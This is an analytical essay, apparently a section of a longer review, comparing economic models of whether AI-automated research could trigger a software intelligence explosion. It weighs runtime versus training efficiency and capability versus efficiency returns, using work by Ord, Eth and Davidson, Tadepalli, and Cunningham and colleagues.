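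Techniques that reduce only the compute needed to run a model, such as quantization and smaller attention caches, could make runtime efficiency grow much faster than training efficiency for a while. Developers can apply some of them to an existing model, which lets them run more AI researchers without a new training run. But training models in experiments, or training a successor, would take as much compute as before.

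In a continuous equation like the one behind *r*, any value of *r* above 1 makes efficiency infinite in a finite time. Real improvements arrive in steps, and Ord proves that efficiency then can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. Ord considers that very unlikely and expects the time per step to reach a minimum. Growth might then settle into a rapid exponential, even if *r* had been above 1. Even so, if efficiency doubled in every two-week cycle, it would increase about 67-million-fold in a year.

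## Can more capable models make up for slow gains in runtime efficiency?

More capable models could make up for slow gains in runtime efficiency if each copy improved enough at research. A software intelligence explosion requires ever more research from the same chips, and a developer can get it by running more copies or by improving each copy. Eth and Davidson expect better copies to matter more. Tadepalli argues that an explosion requires both kinds of progress and that neither can replace the other. The disagreement is partly about what counts as efficiency.

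### Spending training gains on better models

Eth and Davidson divide software progress into efficiency gains and capability gains. With an efficiency gain, a new system uses less compute to do about what the old one did. With a capability gain, it does something the old one couldn't, or does the same things more competently. A developer can turn higher training efficiency into a capability gain by training a larger model on the same chips.

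They use this point to defend the substitution. If a larger, smarter model helps AI research more than extra copies of the old one would, progress could accelerate even if runtime efficiency grew somewhat more slowly than training efficiency. They argue that a training *r* above 1 would then be an even stronger sign of a coming explosion, though still not proof.

Combining gains in capability with gains in runtime efficiency requires a common unit. A capability gain counts as one doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. For example, if 1,000 copies of a new model are as useful for research as 2,000 copies of the old one, software has doubled. This definition doesn't determine how many doublings a given improvement is worth.

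The unit does let us calculate how large the compensation has to be. Suppose training efficiency doubles and the developer keeps training compute fixed. Running a model of the old quality becomes cheaper, by a number of doublings equal to the rate ratio. The developer can also train a better model, as if it had twice the compute. Let *v* be the number of doublings of copies that this better model is worth, after subtracting the higher cost of running it. Progress then accelerates if

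training *r* × (rate ratio + *v*) > 1

The rate ratio here has to leave out overtraining, which would spend the same training gain twice.

With a training *r* of 1.4 and a rate ratio of 0.5, *v* has to be above 0.21. By the Chinchilla rule, doubling effective training compute gives a model with 1.4 times as many parameters, so the same chips can run only 0.7 times as many copies. Each copy would therefore have to do at least 1.6 times as much research as a copy of the old model.

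Davidson puts the total in brackets at about 2, much higher than this minimum, arguing that runtime efficiency counts only the extra copies and not the improved abilities of each copy. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Neither kind of evidence directly measures how much more research a larger language model can do, and Davidson calls the conversion speculative.

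We can roughly check this with Forethought's exchange rates, which equate a doubling of training compute with 1 to 2.1 doublings of running compute. If we subtract half a doubling because the larger model takes more compute to run, *v* is between 0.5 and 1.6, still well above 0.21. However, these rates describe models that think longer about a question, and running a thousand extra copies on separate projects may be more or less valuable than longer thinking.

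On these numbers, better models could easily make up for a rate ratio of 0.5. The margin is smaller if compute for experiments also limits research. When labour has a weight of only one-third, Epoch AI's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the total in brackets has to exceed 1.6. Davidson's figure of 2 is still enough for language models, but not for computer vision, where the estimate falls from 1.26 to 0.42.

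Eth and Davidson also argue from recent history that most of AI's growing economic importance came from new capabilities rather than from doing old tasks with less compute. Developers were more excited by the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 than by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mainly a faster and cheaper version. They concede that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because larger models also needed more hardware. The example is good evidence that copies of a weak model that take little compute to run aren't enough, but it doesn't show that better models can do without gains in runtime efficiency.

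Ord describes models based only on efficiency as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on intelligence as well. This supports the direction of Eth and Davidson's adjustment but not its size. Ord also doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at everything. Recent progress has relied heavily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off on other tasks.

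### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli models AI research as a large set of tasks, some done by AI and the rest by people. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is its useful output per unit of runtime compute on those tasks. The tasks are complements, so doing a lot of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

The table below applies Tadepalli's formula with the paper's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61. Each column has a different amount of AI labour, as a multiple of the human research staff. The entries show total research output as a multiple of what the human staff would produce alone.

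| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10× | AI labour 100× | AI labour 1,000× | Unlimited AI labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Reading down a column shows the effect of capability alone. With AI labour at 10 times the human staff, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% helps a lot, but raising it from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing. Output can't exceed 11, the sum of human and AI labour. The number of chips is fixed, so whenever AI takes on another task, it has less compute for the others.

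Each row shows how output changes when only efficiency improves. If AI can do only half of the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises output from 4.3 to 5.8. The tasks that only people can do limit total output, which economists call the Baumol effect. As Eth and Davidson also point out, people can concentrate on those tasks, so once AI does 95% of the work, each remaining task could get 20 times as much human effort. At that level of automation, Tadepalli's formula limits output to about 2,200 times the human level, or to only 20 times if tasks can't replace one another at all.

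An explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

- Efficiency returns above 1: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles efficiency.
- Capability returns above 1: each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the output that would be possible with unlimited AI labour, shown in the last column of the table.

In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates. If efficiency returns are 0.8, raising capability returns from 2 to 4 can speed up research for a while but can't cause an explosion. This is the opposite of the compensation Eth and Davidson describe.

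Neither condition requires AI to do all of the research. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress still accelerates if that share shrinks fast enough and efficiency grows fast enough.

### How fast are the two growing?

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate has these steps:

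1. Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models has doubled every 131 days.
2. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth and more training compute for the rest. With compute fixed, the time horizon would double about every nine months.
3. Long tasks make up a limited share of all working hours. On Tadepalli's fit, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
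4. Dividing the resulting growth in capability by growth in research staff, and adjusting for how well tasks replace one another, gives the capability returns.

The result is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs:

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
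| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that the data are too weak to read the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli is more confident that efficiency, which had the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations, is the more likely obstacle.

Even that finding depends on a small amount of data about long tasks. Step 3 relies on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. If the fit includes every task over one hour, a doubling of the time horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by about the same amount if tasks can't replace one another at all. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a research project can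 last for months with no agreed measure of success.

The model may also understate how much compute capability gains require. It assumes that a unit of compute is equally productive on every task that AI can do. But new abilities usually take a lot of compute to run at first, so a newly automated task could take up more than its share of the chips. Slow gains in runtime efficiency would then be a bigger problem.

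Besides leaving out compute for experiments, the model has two other limits that Tadepalli acknowledges:

- If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model counts that only as an efficiency gain.
- The model always leaves some tasks to people, so it isn't suited to fully automated research.

The last limit matters for the comparison with Eth and Davidson, whose scenario starts when AI can do every research task. If we set the share of tasks to 100% in Tadepalli's formula, research output is human labour plus AI labour, and the capability condition no longer applies. Efficiency returns still have to exceed 1, but Tadepalli counts doing a task better as part of those returns. So the two arguments are more similar than they seem, at least after full automation.

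### Can many weaker researchers replace a better one?

Standard growth models, including the one Eth and Davidson use, measure research labour as a single quantity, so in them enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

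The answer seems to depend on the task. A thousand students could run a long list of specified tests faster than Radford could alone. One of their thousands of research proposals might also be very good, but somebody would have to recognise it or test them all. Adding more students would produce more proposals without helping much to choose among them.

If no number of weaker copies can match a better model on some task, Eth and Davidson can't express the better model's value on that task as a number of doublings. Capability gains are then worth more on that task than any number of extra copies, which supports their view that capability matters more. This undermines their conversion of capability gains into doublings of *r*, but it is a bigger problem for forecasts that count only copies.

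Quality also can't always replace quantity. A few copies of an extraordinary researcher still have limited time to write code, check results and follow up failures. Tadepalli's model captures this limit by making output depend on all the tasks. But within any one task, the model still assumes that more work can make up for worse work. Tadepalli admits this and considers it easier to accept for a single task than for AI research as a whole.

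### Does doing a task better count as efficiency?

Suppose one in ten of the experiments an AI proposes leads to an improvement. A new model needs the same compute per proposal, but one in five of its experiments succeeds. Eth and Davidson would call this a capability gain, because the AI does the same task better. Tadepalli would call it an efficiency gain, because the AI produces twice as many useful proposals with the same compute. Both would count it as one doubling, so in this example they disagree only about the label.

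Tadepalli's efficiency returns should include improvements in the quality of work, but they are based mainly on how fast the cost of reaching a fixed test score has fallen. That measurement captures better work only if developers can use the improvement to lower the cost of meeting the old standard. It can miss the value of a proposal that no earlier model could have made, however much was spent running it.

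The estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns may therefore be too low by Tadepalli's own definition. If the quality improvements it leaves out added 0.2 a year to efficiency growth, the estimate would rise to 1.3. Nobody has measured their contribution, so it could also be close to zero.

The need for experiments is another reason that better work isn't equivalent to more copies. To get two improvements, the old model has to make 20 proposals, and the developer has to test each with an experiment. Two copies of the old model can write the proposals in half the time, but the developer still has to run all 20 experiments. With the new model, the developer has to run only 10. If the chips can run only 10 experiments a week, doubling the number of old copies produces no extra improvements, whereas switching to the new model doubles the number of improvements.

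When compute for experiments is scarce, better judgement can be worth more than doubling the number of copies. This is the best case for using more capable models to offset slow gains in runtime efficiency, but Tadepalli's model can't represent it because it leaves out experiments. For work that needs few experiments, such as checking code, doubling the number of copies may help just as much as better judgement.

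### Other models that separate capability from efficiency

Cunningham and colleagues avoid converting capability into copies. They argue that nobody understands the returns to intelligence, or the differences between people and AI, well enough to write down how the two combine in research. They prefer to measure how much research speeds up when models improve. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

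return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to training efficiency > 1

The last two factors together give the extra research effort from a gain in training efficiency. Eth and Davidson's argument depends on this quantity, which here comes from data on actual research rather than from an assumed number of equivalent copies.

The first calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. For acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports by AI engineers that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it needs to be, although they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

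This is weak evidence that more capable models have not fully made up for slow gains in runtime efficiency so far. People still do much of the research, so the value of better models could jump as AI takes over the remaining tasks. METR (2026), a short note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

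Cunningham and colleagues also allow for Tadepalli's objection. If capability and running compute are strong complements, slow growth in running compute could limit what better models add to research. But their formula lets the measured response of research effort fall if running compute becomes scarce, instead of building in a fixed requirement for both capability and running compute.

A 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek covers the wider economy as well as AI research. As Ord describes it, the model assumes AI can do research as well as a person and uses computational efficiency to represent progress. Tadepalli says it also examines how fast AI takes over new tasks, which plays a similar role to capability growth in Tadepalli's own model.

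World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains why that speed matters. It estimates that explosive growth requires automating only 13% of tasks, but this assumes that the tasks left to people can't become a bottleneck. If they do, each additional AI worker adds less to output and growth trails off, though automating new tasks fast enough can offset this. This is consistent with Tadepalli's view that efficiency alone may not be enough, but it doesn't show that more capable models would be enough without efficiency gains.

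AI could also change the rate ratio. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with problems whose answers take few resources to check, such as making models cheaper to run. Designing better model architectures is harder because testing a design takes more resources. Automated research might therefore improve runtime efficiency faster than the historical record suggests, at least until such improvements reach their ceilings.
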